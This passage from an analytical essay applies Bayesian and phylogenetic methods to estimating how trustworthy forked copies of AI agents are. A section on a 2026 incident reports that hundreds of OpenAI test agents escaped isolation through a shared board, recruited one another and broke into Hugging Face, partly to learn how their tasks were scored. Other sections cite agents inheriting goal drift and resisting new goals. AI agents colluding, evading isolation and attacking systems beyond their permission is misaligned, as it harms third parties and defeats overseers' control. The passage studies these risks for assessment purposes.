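A full copy remembers its ancestor's jobs and can honestly list them as part of its own past. In the running example the ancestor has no observed jobs, but suppose it had done 100 without a breach. Each of the forty siblings could then present a record of 150 jobs. A client who added these records would find 40 breaches in 6,000 jobs, a rate of 0.67%. The lineage did only 2,100 jobs, so the actual rate is 1.9%.

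The client has counted the ancestor's 100 jobs forty times. Forty copies of the same log entry have a correlation of 1, so their effective sample size is 1. The mistake gets worse with each fork, and a dishonest owner could exploit it by starting another 1,000 copies, which would add 100,000 clean jobs to the total without any new work. The same mistake could also be unfair to a lineage, since one breach by the ancestor would appear in every descendant's record and look like a habit.

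To avoid this, the client should count each job once, at the point in the family tree where a mind did it. If copy 7 did 30 jobs and the owner then copied it, those 30 jobs belong to the branch before the second fork. Both later copies have those jobs in their pasts, but the jobs count only once in the lineage's record.

This is harder if the client sees only a summary of each copy's record. Suppose each of the forty siblings comes with a Beta distribution that started from Beta(1, 1) and already includes the ancestor's 100 clean jobs. The part they all share is Beta(1, 101). The client multiplies the forty distributions and divides by the shared part 39 times, so that it is counted only once. The result is Beta(41, 2061), the same as the client would get from 40 breaches in 2,100 jobs.

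A client can also count the ancestor's record twice in a subtler way, by using it to set the lineage prior and then updating that prior on everything the forty-first copy remembers doing. With a prior of Beta(2, 98), one breach in the copy's ten jobs since the fork gives an estimate of 2.7%. If the client wrongly counts all 110 jobs the copy remembers, still with one breach, the estimate falls to 1.4%. If the prior already covers the jobs before the fork, the copy's own record should include only what it has done since.

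### Clean tests that may be correlated

Engineers who certify safety software often have a long series of tests with no failures, and they usually treat the tests as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if an engineer has some doubt about their independence.

Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate *x* and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent. If λ is greater than *x*, failures and successes both come in clusters. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, because it only has to pass the first one.

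An engineer may think such correlation is unlikely but be unable to rule it out. Salako and Zhao therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*. The engineer specifies only a few probabilities, such as a 75% chance that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The engineer then looks among the priors consistent with those probabilities for the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

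The surprising result is that clean tests can eventually reduce this confidence. A simplified example shows how. Suppose the engineer wants a failure rate no worse than 1 in 10,000 and starts with these beliefs:

- a 75% chance that the rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tests are independent
- a 20% chance that the rate is just above 1 in 10,000 and the tests are independent
- a 5% chance that the rate is just above 1 in 10,000 and every test repeats the first

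At first, clean tests are evidence against the second possibility, and after 40,000 of them the engineer's confidence has risen from 75% to 90%. But even the good system would probably fail at least once in several hundred thousand tests, while the perfectly correlated system almost certainly would not. So the engineer's confidence falls to 85% after 100,000 clean tests and below 1% after a million.

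Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider a system that passes 100,000 tests. An engineer who assumes the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the system's failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If the engineer allows a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the conservative method supports 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10.

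There are two exceptions. First, if the software may have no faults, clean tests cannot destroy confidence in this way, since a perfect system would also pass every test. With a 70% prior chance of perfection and a 5% chance of positive correlation, clean tests could raise the engineer's confidence towards 93%, but no higher. Second, a few failures can help. A perfectly correlated system would either always fail or always pass, so a mixture of results rules out perfect correlation. After that, further successes can make the engineer more confident, though each failure means many more successes are needed.

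These are worst-case results, and most engineers would not hold the worst-case prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that the worst prior depends on the claim and the test results, so no single prior is conservative for every purpose. Still, an engineer who rejects the pessimistic explanation needs a reason. Salako and Zhao suggest ways it could be true. For example, the tests may all have been easy, or the procedure for checking the answers may have missed failures.

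The same reasoning applies to copies, which are in effect one system running many times in parallel. The lineage in the example has 40 breaches scattered among 1,960 clean jobs, so its outcomes cannot be perfectly correlated. A lineage with no breaches in 2,000 jobs would look safer, but the client would have more reason to ask whether those jobs really differed.

### One sibling's breach

Correlation reduces the value of many similar results, but it can make a single breach much more informative. For two copies with the same breach rate *m*,

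probability of a breach by the second, given one by the first = m + ρ(1 − m)

With a rate of 2%, this is 2% if the outcomes are independent and 51% if their correlation is 0.5.

Suppose the client thinks there is a 5% chance that the saved state contained a flaw that every copy inherited. The flaw matters only under a certain *trigger*, such as finding a client's password in plain view. Under the trigger, a flawed copy commits a breach half the time and a sound copy 1% of the time. Before seeing any results, the client should expect our copy, the forty-first, to commit a breach under the trigger with probability

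0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.45%

Now one sibling meets the trigger and commits a breach. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the flaw rises to 0.025/0.0345, or 72%. The forecast for our copy becomes

0.725 × 0.50 + 0.275 × 0.01 = 36.5%

Our copy has done nothing new, but the client now has good reason to keep it away from passwords.

| What the client learns about the siblings | Probability of the flaw | Forecast for our copy under the trigger |
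|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 3.5% |
| One breach under the trigger | 72% | 36.5% |
| One breach and one clean job under the trigger | 57% | 29% |
| Two breaches under the trigger | 99% | 49.6% |
| One clean job under the trigger | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Five clean jobs under the trigger | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The Beta model would have given a very different result. One more breach changes the siblings' record from 40 in 2,000 to 41 in 2,001, and raises the average from 2.00% to 2.05%. That model counts the new breach as one more like the others, whereas the client here is considering a specific fault that would make breaches common in one kind of situation. The client's approach makes sense if they have a plausible shared cause in mind and know that the sibling met the trigger.

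The forecast depends heavily on the 5% chance the client gave the flaw. If that had been 0.5%, the sibling's breach would have raised the forecast from 1.2% to 10.8%. This is still a ninefold increase, but the client might then prefer to test a few more copies before taking any costly precautions.

The origin of the flaw also matters. If it was in the original saved state, all forty-one copies have it. If it entered one branch later, only copies made from that branch afterwards inherit it. If the fault is in a tool that some of the copies use, the client should worry about those copies, whichever branch they belong to.

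### When a local cause explains the breach

Suppose the client then learns that someone had tampered with the sibling in a way that would have caused a breach whether or not it had the flaw. The breach is then no longer evidence about the flaw, so the probability of the flaw returns to 5% and the forecast for our copy returns to 3.5%. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. Two possible causes may be unrelated, but once we know their common effect has occurred, learning that one of them was present makes the other less likely.

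A partial explanation removes only part of the suspicion. If the tampering alone would cause a breach half the time, a breach is still more likely in a flawed sibling (75%) than in a sound one (50.5%). The probability of the flaw is then 7.2%, and the forecast is 4.6%.

The client should also consider whether the explanation is true, because an owner who wants to keep renting out the other copies has a motive to blame tampering. If the client thinks the explanation is equally likely to be true or false, the forecast should be halfway between 3.5% and 36.5%, which is 20%.

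Tampering is not always a local cause. If the attacker got in through a server that hosts the whole lineage, our copy may have been altered too. If the attacker sent a message that persuaded the sibling to break its rules, the same message might work on every copy. The breach would then be evidence of another shared weakness rather than of the password flaw.

### When the trigger never arose

If the siblings had done 2,000 jobs without a breach but had never met the trigger, a password in plain view, the probability of the flaw would still be 5%, and the forecast for our copy under the trigger would still be 3.5%. Flawed and sound copies behave alike outside the trigger, so the clean record is equally likely whether or not the copies have the flaw. Another 2,000 jobs of the same kind would not change this, but five clean jobs under the trigger would lower the forecast to 1.1%.

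The client often will not know whether the trigger arose. If it arises independently in about one job in 1,000, the siblings probably encountered it about twice. Their clean record would then lower the probability of the flaw from 5% to 1.9%. If it arises in one job in 100,000, their clean record would hardly change the probability.

This calculation is too optimistic if the trigger tends to arise for all copies at once, as it might with a software update that reaches every copy on the same day. Before the update, none of the 2,000 jobs could have revealed the flaw, however many copies shared the work. Afterward, dozens of copies could commit the same breach within hours. This is an example of Salako and Zhao's worry that all the tests may have been easy.

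### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the main independent account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 of those joined the attack.

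Most of the agents were instances of one model. METR attributes about 95% of them to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though it could not exclude a small contribution from others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also says that a single research prototype, which the company did not intend to release, was mainly responsible. But the agents were not full copies in the sense of the running example. They had different tasks and computing budgets, and each had built up its own history by the time it found the board.

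Any estimate of the chance that an instance of this model would join an attack depends on which agents are counted. The 700 that joined were 58% of the 1,200, but some of the 1,200 had finished their runs before the attack began. Among the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board at the time, more than 90% joined. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and 700 is only a few per cent of those. But most of the others apparently never used the board, so their failure to join shows little about what they would have done if they had.

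The agents' conduct also varied considerably, so sharing a model evidently did not determine what every instance would do. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another took part but avoided steps it thought posed serious ethical risks. However, METR found that ethical hesitation very rarely changed an agent's behaviour.

The agents also did not decide independently. Participation among agents on the board rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed an important finding. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The systems classified 97 as wanting information about how their tasks would be scored, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, but the messages clearly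 show that agents were recruiting and directing one another.

The hierarchical model assumes that copies' outcomes are independent once the client knows their dispositions. That assumption fails when copies can talk, because one copy's decision may cause another's. Seven hundred agents joining one attack is therefore much weaker evidence than 700 agents each starting an attack alone. The client should count the joint attack as one incident when estimating how often such attacks begin. It is better evidence about how instances respond when peers ask for help with an attack already under way, but all the observations still come from a single episode.

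Several explanations fit what happened. The model may have had a strong disposition to cheat, which would have appeared in any setting. It may have cheated mainly because many of the tasks were impossible, which METR thinks drove agents to look for ways around the rules. Or it may have been unusually willing to go along with other agents. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether that was the cause. Instances of a second model were also among the attackers, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one lineage, but they were reading the same messages as the first model's instances.

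A good way to separate these explanations would be to start fresh instances of the model one at a time, varying whether each gets an impossible task and whether it gets messages from peers, and see which ones cheat. METR could not do this because it had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

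## How separate experience weakens the inference

Two full copies are identical at the fork but then diverge, because each remembers only its own jobs. One may book travel for a patient employer while the other works for people who keep asking it to cut corners. The siblings' record therefore becomes a less reliable guide to the forty-first copy as time passes. To estimate how much less reliable, the client needs a model of how dispositions change. Biologists already have a model of this kind for species that descend from a common ancestor.

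### A random walk from the fork

Suppose each copy's disposition shifts slightly every month, upwards as often as downwards, and that no shift depends on earlier ones or on what happens to other copies. This is a *random walk*, whose continuous version is Brownian motion. Each month's shift has a variance of *d*, the *drift rate*. The variances of independent shifts add up, so after *t* months a copy's disposition has a variance of *dt* around the ancestor's disposition at the fork.

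How uncertain the client remains about the copy depends on which relatives the client knows. Imagine that some relatives have such long records that the client knows their dispositions exactly, and has no other information about the family:

- If the client knows the ancestor's disposition at the fork, only the copy's own shifts are unknown. They have a variance of *dt*.
- If the client knows one sibling, the copy and the sibling differ by both sets of shifts, because each has moved away from the ancestor separately. The variance is 2*dt*.
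- If the client knows *m* siblings (*m* counts siblings here, not breaches), their average differs from the ancestor by the average of *m* independent sets of shifts, which has a variance of *dt*/*m*. Adding the copy's own shifts gives *dt*(1 + 1/*m*).

With forty siblings the variance is 1.025*dt*, and another million would barely reduce it. Only the copy's own record can bring the variance below *dt*, because the relatives did not go through the copy's own experiences.

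Under the model, a sibling's first jobs after the fork are better evidence about the copy than its latest ones. A sibling that did a job *s* months after the fork had already been shifting separately for *s* months, so its disposition then differs from the copy's present one with a variance of *d*(*t* + *s*), which grows with *s*. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, similarly notes that fossils from close to the common ancestor deserve more weight than species further from it.

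### How fast the prior weight falls

If all the copies forked on the same day, the variance between them after *t* months is

τ² = τ₀² + *dt*

where τ₀² is any difference that already existed at the fork, for instance because the owner left something out of the copies. Suppose κ was 1,000 at the fork, which means a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points between copies, and that each month adds as much variance as there was at the start. With a breach rate of 2%, κ + 1 equals 0.0196/τ², so

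κ after *t* months = 1,001/(1 + *t*) − 1

This gives a κ of about 99 after 9 months and 9 after 99 months. For a copy with one breach in ten jobs, the estimated breach rate is 2.1% with κ at its starting value, 2.7% after 9 months and 6.2% after 99 months.

Better copying would not have helped much. If κ had been 10,000 at the fork and the drift rate the same, κ would still be only 109 after nine months, because by then almost all the variance would come from drift after the fork.

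Drift also makes the copy's own record go out of date. At this drift rate, if a copy does ten jobs a month, each monthly update should give about 10% of the weight to the latest month's results and 90% to the previous estimate. A job's weight then halves roughly every seven months. Engineers call this kind of running estimate a *Kalman filter* and use it to track moving objects.

A breach rate cannot fall below zero, so over long periods the random walk is better applied to the log-odds of a breach. Starting from a rate of 2%, a shift of one unit up raises the rate to 5.3%, while a shift of one unit down lowers it only to 0.7%. Once the copies have spread out with a standard deviation of one unit, half of them are still below 2%, but their average is 3.1%. Random drift therefore makes a reliable lineage worse on average, and a client who keeps using the old 2% will underestimate the risk.

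### Copies of copies

When an owner makes copies from copies, some copies are more closely related than others. Under the random walk, the variance of the difference between two copies is *d* times the total time they have spent apart, counted along both branches.

Suppose the forty siblings forked ten months ago, but the owner made the forty-first copy from copy 7 only last month. If the client knew copy 7's present disposition exactly, the remaining variance would be 2*d*. Knowing the original ancestor exactly would leave 10*d*, so one close relative would be better than any number of distant ones. In practice the client has only copy 7's short record. At the drift rate above, that record would need about 115 recent jobs to be as good a guide as the 1,950 jobs of the other thirty-nine siblings.

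*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) showed biologists why they shouldn't treat related species as independent data points. To test whether brain size goes with body size, for example, they would often plot one point per species and ignore the family tree. Felsenstein imagined two species that each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. A plot of all 200 has only as much information as a plot of two. A client who counts 200 new copies of two old branches as 200 separate minds makes the same mistake.

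Felsenstein's remedy is to use the differences between sister species. Sisters differ only because of what happened after they separated, so the difference between one pair is independent of the difference between any other pair. The biologist records the difference, replaces the pair with a weighted average that estimates their ancestor, and moves one level down the tree. Felsenstein lengthens the branch below the ancestor to allow for the error in that estimate. If both sisters have branches of length *t*, the extra length is *t*/2, which is the 1/*m* term in the client's formula with two siblings.

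Ané calculated how little information a large family can provide about its ancestor. For estimating the size of an ancestral plant's flowers, 25 living species provided about as much information as 5.5 independent ones. In a family tree of 49 mammals, the effective sample size was 6.1. The limit depends on how many branches leave the ancestor and how long they run before dividing. If the ancestor split into two branches and neither forked again for *t* months, the variance of any estimate of the ancestor is at least *dt*/2, however many copies come later.

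About fifteen well-chosen species gave nearly as much information as either full tree. A client who can test only a few siblings and wants to know about the ancestor should therefore pick them from branches that separated early. To predict a particular copy, the client should also test its closest relatives.

### Predicting an animal from its relatives

Animal breeders have a problem very like the client's. They want to predict the genetic merit of one animal, such as a young bull, from records of its relatives. *Methods to estimate breeding values in honey bees* sets out the model that the American geneticist Charles Henderson used:

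merit of offspring = ½ × father's merit + ½ × mother's merit + δ

The last term, δ, is the chance effect of which genes the offspring gets from each parent. It is independent from one offspring to the next, so no one could predict it even with perfect knowledge of the parents. If the parents are unrelated and merit has a variance of *V* in the population, each parent's half contributes *V*/4 and δ contributes the remaining *V*/2.

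In the equation for a copy, its disposition is the ancestor's whole disposition plus the copy's own shifts since the fork. These shifts correspond to δ, and their variance, *dt*, is the part that relatives cannot help to predict. A full copy starts with no δ and acquires it through experience, whereas a calf has its δ from conception.

Henderson's method, *best linear unbiased prediction* (BLUP), weights each relative's record by how closely the relative is related to the animal and how much information the record contains. According to the American Society of Animal Science, Henderson's equations need far less computing than other ways of getting the same predictions, and they made many previously unworkable problems solvable. Robinson (1991) points out in *That BLUP is a Good Thing* that the same method yields the Kalman filter and the actuaries' credibility theory.

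The owner's log of forks can establish who descends from whom and when they separated, so a client who has it could use these methods with a better family tree than most biologists have. Felsenstein warned that biologists hardly ever know the tree in enough detail. *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* adds that researchers often fail to check the assumptions behind his method, including that the tree and its branch lengths are correct.

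Dispositions may not follow a random walk. Felsenstein had doubts about this even for species, because lasting pressures can keep pushing a lineage in the same direction, and shared weather or predators can make separate lineages change together. Both could easily happen to copies. An employer who always rewards shortcuts would push a copy steadily one way, and a new tool could change the habits of every copy that uses it.

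### Drift with a pull towards a centre

In a random walk, the variance grows without limit. In the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, a pull towards some central value limits it. *Assessing the Goodness of Fit of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* compares this pull to a rubber band. If α is the strength of the pull, copies that were identical at the fork have a variance of

*d*/(2α) × (1 − e^(−2α*t*))

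At first this variance grows by about *d* a month, as it would without the pull. It then levels off at *d*/(2α), where the pull removes as much variance as the new shifts add.

The table uses the earlier drift rate and a pull that halves a copy's distance from the centre every six months (α = 0.116). The pull also reduces any variance present at the fork. The estimates are for a copy with one breach in ten jobs, when the lineage's average is still 2%.

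| Months since the fork | κ with unlimited drift | Estimate | κ with the pull | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.1% | 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 9 | 99 | 2.7% | 255 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 39 | 3.6% | 231 | 2.3% |
| 99 | 9 | 6.2% | 230 | 2.3% |

If the copies are pulled toward a centre, the siblings' record stays useful for as long as the copies run, but the ancestor's record does not unless the ancestor was already near the centre. After two years, its descendants keep only a sixteenth of its original distance from the centre. If that distance was large, the siblings' latest jobs are by then better evidence than their first ones, whereas under unlimited drift the first jobs are better evidence.

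A pull toward a centre also makes large families more informative. The correlation between two copies from their common ancestor fades as they spend time apart, so each copy becomes a nearly independent measurement of the centre. Many copies can then locate it precisely even if they all descend from two old branches. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) defines an effective sample size for both processes, which a client can use to work out how much information a given tree provides under either.

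### What could pull copies together

An owner could retrain all the copies on the same material, merge their memories, or let them learn from one another's output. Retraining towards a fixed standard draws the copies towards that standard, whereas the other two methods draw them towards their own average, which can change.

Suppose the owner merges memories once a month, and each merger moves every copy's disposition halfway to the lineage's average. Halving the distances divides the variance by four, and the next month of experience adds *d* to it. The variance soon settles into a cycle between *d*/3 just after a merger and 4*d*/3 just before the next. At the drift rate above, κ would stay between about 750 and 3,000 indefinitely.

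The average would still drift, though slowly. *Phylogenetic dynamics of MRCA ages and empirical moments of a Brownian trait* (2026) proves that when *n* lineages follow random walks, the variance of their average grows at *d*/*n* while *n* is constant, where *d* is the rate for a single lineage. Mergers that only move copies towards their average do not change this rate. The average of forty copies would take forty months to gain as much variance as a single copy gains in one.

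That result depends on the copies' shifts being independent. If they all learn from one popular copy, its bad habit could spread to the whole lineage within a month. The copies would still be alike, so κ would stay high and the client could still pool their recent records. But records from before the habit spread would make every copy look too trustworthy, and the high κ could hide how far the whole lineage has shifted.

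### Agents that exchanged memories

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent's accumulated memory affects its behaviour. Fifty agents in a simulated world could post publicly, send private messages and join group chats. They all used the same language model, but each had its own *persona*, a fixed description of who it was, and wrote its own memories. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from identical starting conditions, so the runs differed only because of random sampling and the timing of the agents' turns.

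In a separate world, the researchers added a fifty-first agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They later gave its memories to twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas, and tested these agents on 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The new memories moved them about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent. Combining the authoritarian persona with the ordinary agents' memories had almost as large an effect.

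The effect also appeared in a running world. The authoritarian agent had stopped communicating by the time of the test. An ordinary agent given the authoritarian agent's memories and conversation history took no action on any of the platforms for 24 hours, but took 49 actions when it had its own history.

Copies with the same weights and instructions could therefore behave very differently if their memories diverged enough. But siblings would probably diverge much less than these agents did. All twenty pairs used the same extreme donor, whose memories reflected a persona that the ordinary agents never had. Full copies start with the same persona and memories, so they are likely to notice and write down similar things. The measures did not count breaches of trust.

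The ten runs are closer to the client's situation, because they gave each of the fifty agents ten copies that started alike and then had separate experiences. The copies mostly formed different relationships: 544 pairs of agents became steady partners in at least one run, but only 23 pairs did so in four or more. That was still nearly twice the 12 pairs that Alisch and colleagues expected from how sociable each agent was, so something in the shared starting state continued to influence the copies. The researchers did not find this excess with a different model, Llama 4 Scout.

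Alisch and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found both divergence and convergence among agents. In one, agents that began alike developed different personalities by interacting with one another. In another, populations of agents converged on shared naming conventions.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports both tendencies in the same six agents, which ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had its own memory and could rewrite the files that described its identity. The researchers measured how easily they could tell the agents apart by their writing. In the agents' unprompted writing, the differences grew from early April to mid-May and then levelled off, as they would if some pull limited how far the agents could drift. In conversation with one another, the agents were hard to tell apart throughout.

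This is only weak evidence about copies. The six agents used four different language models, and the researchers kept changing the system during the experiment. Their measure also depends heavily on what an agent writes about, so two agents that behaved equally well could look very different if one composed music and the other wrote essays.

### Drift inherited from the context

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, instructed AI agents to maximise profit while managing a simulated hedge fund. Messages from stakeholders pressed the agents to protect the environment instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted from its goal, while the newer models, all from 2025, kept to theirs almost perfectly.

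Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Its past decisions were still in their *context*, the text a model can see while it works. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Across the stock-trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift. The effect was much weaker when the agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room.

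A copy may work under ordinary pressure for months with almost no change, then shift a long way after one bad stretch of context, so a steady random walk doesn't describe this behaviour well. The client should worry more about whether the copy has been through a stretch like that than about how many months have passed.

As with the password flaw, it matters when the bad stretch happened. If it came before the fork, all forty-one copies inherited it. If only the forty-first copy picked it up afterward, its siblings' clean records are little reassurance. Even copies with the same bad context may respond differently, since most of the models varied considerably between runs.

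New instructions may not undo what an agent has learned from its own past. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did. An owner who corrects a copy's instructions should therefore check how it then behaves before telling clients the problem is fixed.

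### Estimating the drift rate

The client can estimate *d* by comparing copies of different ages. Suppose a lineage has 1,000 copies that forked two months ago and 1,000 that forked twelve months ago. Each copy has recently done 50 jobs of the same kind, and both groups have an average breach rate of 2%. By chance alone, the number of breaches per copy would have a variance of 0.98. The client finds a variance of 1.10 among the younger copies and 1.58 among the older ones.

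The excess over luck is 0.12 for the younger group and 0.60 for the older. Dividing each by 50 × 49 gives the variance between the copies' true breach rates: 0.49 squared percentage points for the younger group and 2.45 for the older. The variance grew by 1.96 in ten months, so *d* is about 0.2 squared percentage points a month, the same drift rate as in the earlier calculations. Extending the line back to the fork gives a starting variance of 0.1, which corresponds to a κ of about 2,000.

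Forty siblings would be too few to estimate *d* from the difference in variance between the two ages. That difference is 0.48, and in a group of twenty copies with 50 jobs each, chance alone would typically change the measured variance by about 0.4. A client with a small lineage needs much longer records or an estimate of *d* from a similar lineage.

The client can also estimate *d* from Felsenstein's differences, as LibreTexts' *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts* explains for species. For each pair of sister copies, the client squares the difference between their breach rates, subtracts the part expected from luck, and divides by twice the number of months since they separated. Averaging the results over many pairs gives an estimate of *d*. Ané proves that estimates of the drift rate keep improving as the number of relatives grows, even when estimates of the ancestor do not. This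 may fail if the tree is wrong or the dispositions do not follow a random walk.

Two ages are not enough to tell unlimited drift from drift limited by a pull, because a straight line and a flattening curve can both pass through two points. The client needs at least a third group, preferably much older. The clonal fish became less alike over ten weeks, but that alone doesn't show whether they would have kept diverging for a year.

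### Known differences in experience

Elapsed time is only a proxy for experience. A copy that has been switched off for a year should be in the same state as before, while one that has done 3,000 jobs may have changed a lot. Felsenstein measured the branches of his trees in units of expected change instead of years, and a client could similarly measure separation by the number of jobs or the amount of new memory. Some branches of the family can also drift faster than others. *A variable-rate quantitative trait evolution model using penalized-likelihood* describes models that allow the rate of change to vary across a tree.

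If the client knows what the copies experienced, it is better to include those experiences in the regression as covariates. Suppose half the copies have worked for employers who push them to cut corners, and these copies now have an average breach rate of 3.5%, compared with 0.5% for the rest. A client who doesn't know which copies had these employers will see large, unexplained differences between copies and calculate a κ of about 79. Any copy with one breach in ten jobs then gets an estimate of 2.9%.

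Most of what looked like random drift was a predictable response to experience, so a client who knows about the employers can pool the two groups separately. If κ is 1,000 within each group, the same record gives an estimate of 3.6% for a copy that had such employers and 0.6% for one that did not.

Plant breeders do the same with clones. *Genomic Estimated Breeding Values Using Genomic Relationship Matrices* applies Henderson's method to 165 cloned pine trees and allows for covariates such as where the trees grew. Without such an adjustment, a breeder could attribute the effects of good soil to a tree's genes.

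Sister copies are especially useful for estimating the effect of an experience. If only one had demanding employers, the difference in the copies' conduct is evidence about those employers' effect, even if the client knows nothing about the ancestor. Ané shows that many such pairs can give a precise estimate when the covariate, here the kind of employer, varies throughout the tree.

The estimate is much less reliable if all the copies with demanding employers come from one branch. That branch may have drifted towards more breaches before its copies met those employers, and adding more copies from it would not show whether the earlier drift or the employers caused the breaches. An owner who wants to know what an experience does to a lineage should give that experience to randomly chosen copies from every branch.

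## How self-modification breaks the link to the past

Experience mostly changes a copy gradually, but an edit can change it all at once. The owner may retrain its weights or replace its instructions. The copy may also deliberately change its own weights, code, memory or instructions, which is called *self-modification*. If the forty-first copy rewrote part of its own code just before starting its ten jobs, its siblings' 2,000 jobs were done by minds without the new code.

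An edit will often leave a copy's breach rate exactly where it was, for example if the new code only changes how the copy formats invoices. But there is a small chance that the edit disabled whatever kept the copy out of private files, in which case the client can't use the old rate to estimate the new one. Drift, by contrast, changes every copy's rate, almost always by a small amount. Lowering κ, as if the edit were a burst of fast drift, therefore describes most edits badly, because it averages the two possibilities into a moderate change that is unlikely under either.

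### A prior with two parts

It is better to keep the two possibilities apart. With probability 1 − *q* the lineage's record still applies to the edited copy, and with probability *q* it does not:

prior for the edited copy = (1 − q) × Beta(2, 98) + q × Beta(1, 1)

Beta(2, 98) is the lineage prior with κ = 100, and Beta(1, 1) treats all breach rates as equally likely. Together they form a *mixture prior*, like the one the client used earlier to allow a 1% chance of a hidden fault. Here someone has changed the copy, so the client might set *q* at 10%.

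The copy's own jobs then change *q* by Bayes' rule:

new q = q × L₁ / (q × L₁ + (1 − q) × L₀)

L₀ and L₁ are the probabilities of the copy's record under the lineage prior and the flat prior. For one breach in ten jobs, L₀ is 15.4%. L₁ is 1/11, or 9.1%, because the flat prior makes every number of breaches from zero to ten equally likely. So *q* falls from 10% to 6.2%. The lineage part of the prior updates to a mean of 2.7% and the flat part to 16.7%, for a weighted average of 3.6%.

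| Breaches in ten jobs | Probability that the record no longer applies | Estimate with the mixture | Estimate with Beta(2, 98) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 6.2% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 34% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 84% | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 41.1% | 5.5% |

A single Beta distribution cannot do this. One with the same mean as the mixture (6.8%) and the same standard deviation (17 percentage points) has a κ of only 1.2. Its estimate for the copy with one breach would be 9.7%, which discards nearly everything the client learned from the siblings. With the mixture, the client relies on the siblings' record as long as the copy behaves like them, and quickly stops relying on it once the copy behaves differently.

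One breach in ten jobs is a fairly good result under the flat prior, which implies about five, so it makes the client more confident that the edit did no damage. If the client expects milder damage and replaces the flat part with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, the same result raises *q* to 16%, but the estimate hardly changes, at 3.9%. After four breaches, the estimate is 24% instead of 41%. The choice of alternative therefore matters most for the copies that look worst, though few clients would hire a copy at either figure.

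Statisticians who design clinical trials use priors of this kind. In *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, Heinz Schmidli and colleagues (2014) build a prior for a new trial's control group from the control groups of earlier trials and mix in a vague component. If the new patients fare very differently from the earlier ones, the vague component gains weight and the earlier trials lose their influence.

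The owner's history of edits can help the client choose *q*. If the owner has edited copies from this lineage thirty times, and fresh tests found a clear change in conduct after three of those edits, then 10% is a sensible value for the next edit. This assumes that the next edit is as likely to change conduct as the earlier ones were, which would not hold if those were small bug fixes and the next is a complete rewrite of the instructions.

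Small risks also add up. If each edit has an independent 10% chance of breaking the link, the siblings' record has a 35% chance of still applying after ten edits. At 2% per edit, a copy that edits itself every week would reach that same 35% in a year.

### Confidence that the new version is no worse

Owners usually edit a copy to improve it, and a client may want to give them some credit for that. Engineers have the same problem when a new version of safety software replaces an old one with a long record. American regulators approve some medical devices on the ground that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent". Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turn this idea into a probability:

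P(new failure rate ≤ old failure rate) = c

Here *c* is the engineer's confidence that the new system is no worse than the existing one. Littlewood and colleagues combine it with conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Salako and Zhao used for correlated tests.

Suppose the client knows that the unedited copies breach in exactly 2% of jobs, and is 90% confident that the edit did not raise that rate. In the worst case, the edit either left the rate at 2% or made the copy breach in every job. The expected breach rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%, compared with 6.8% under the mixture. Ten clean jobs would bring the worst-case expected rate down to 2.4%.

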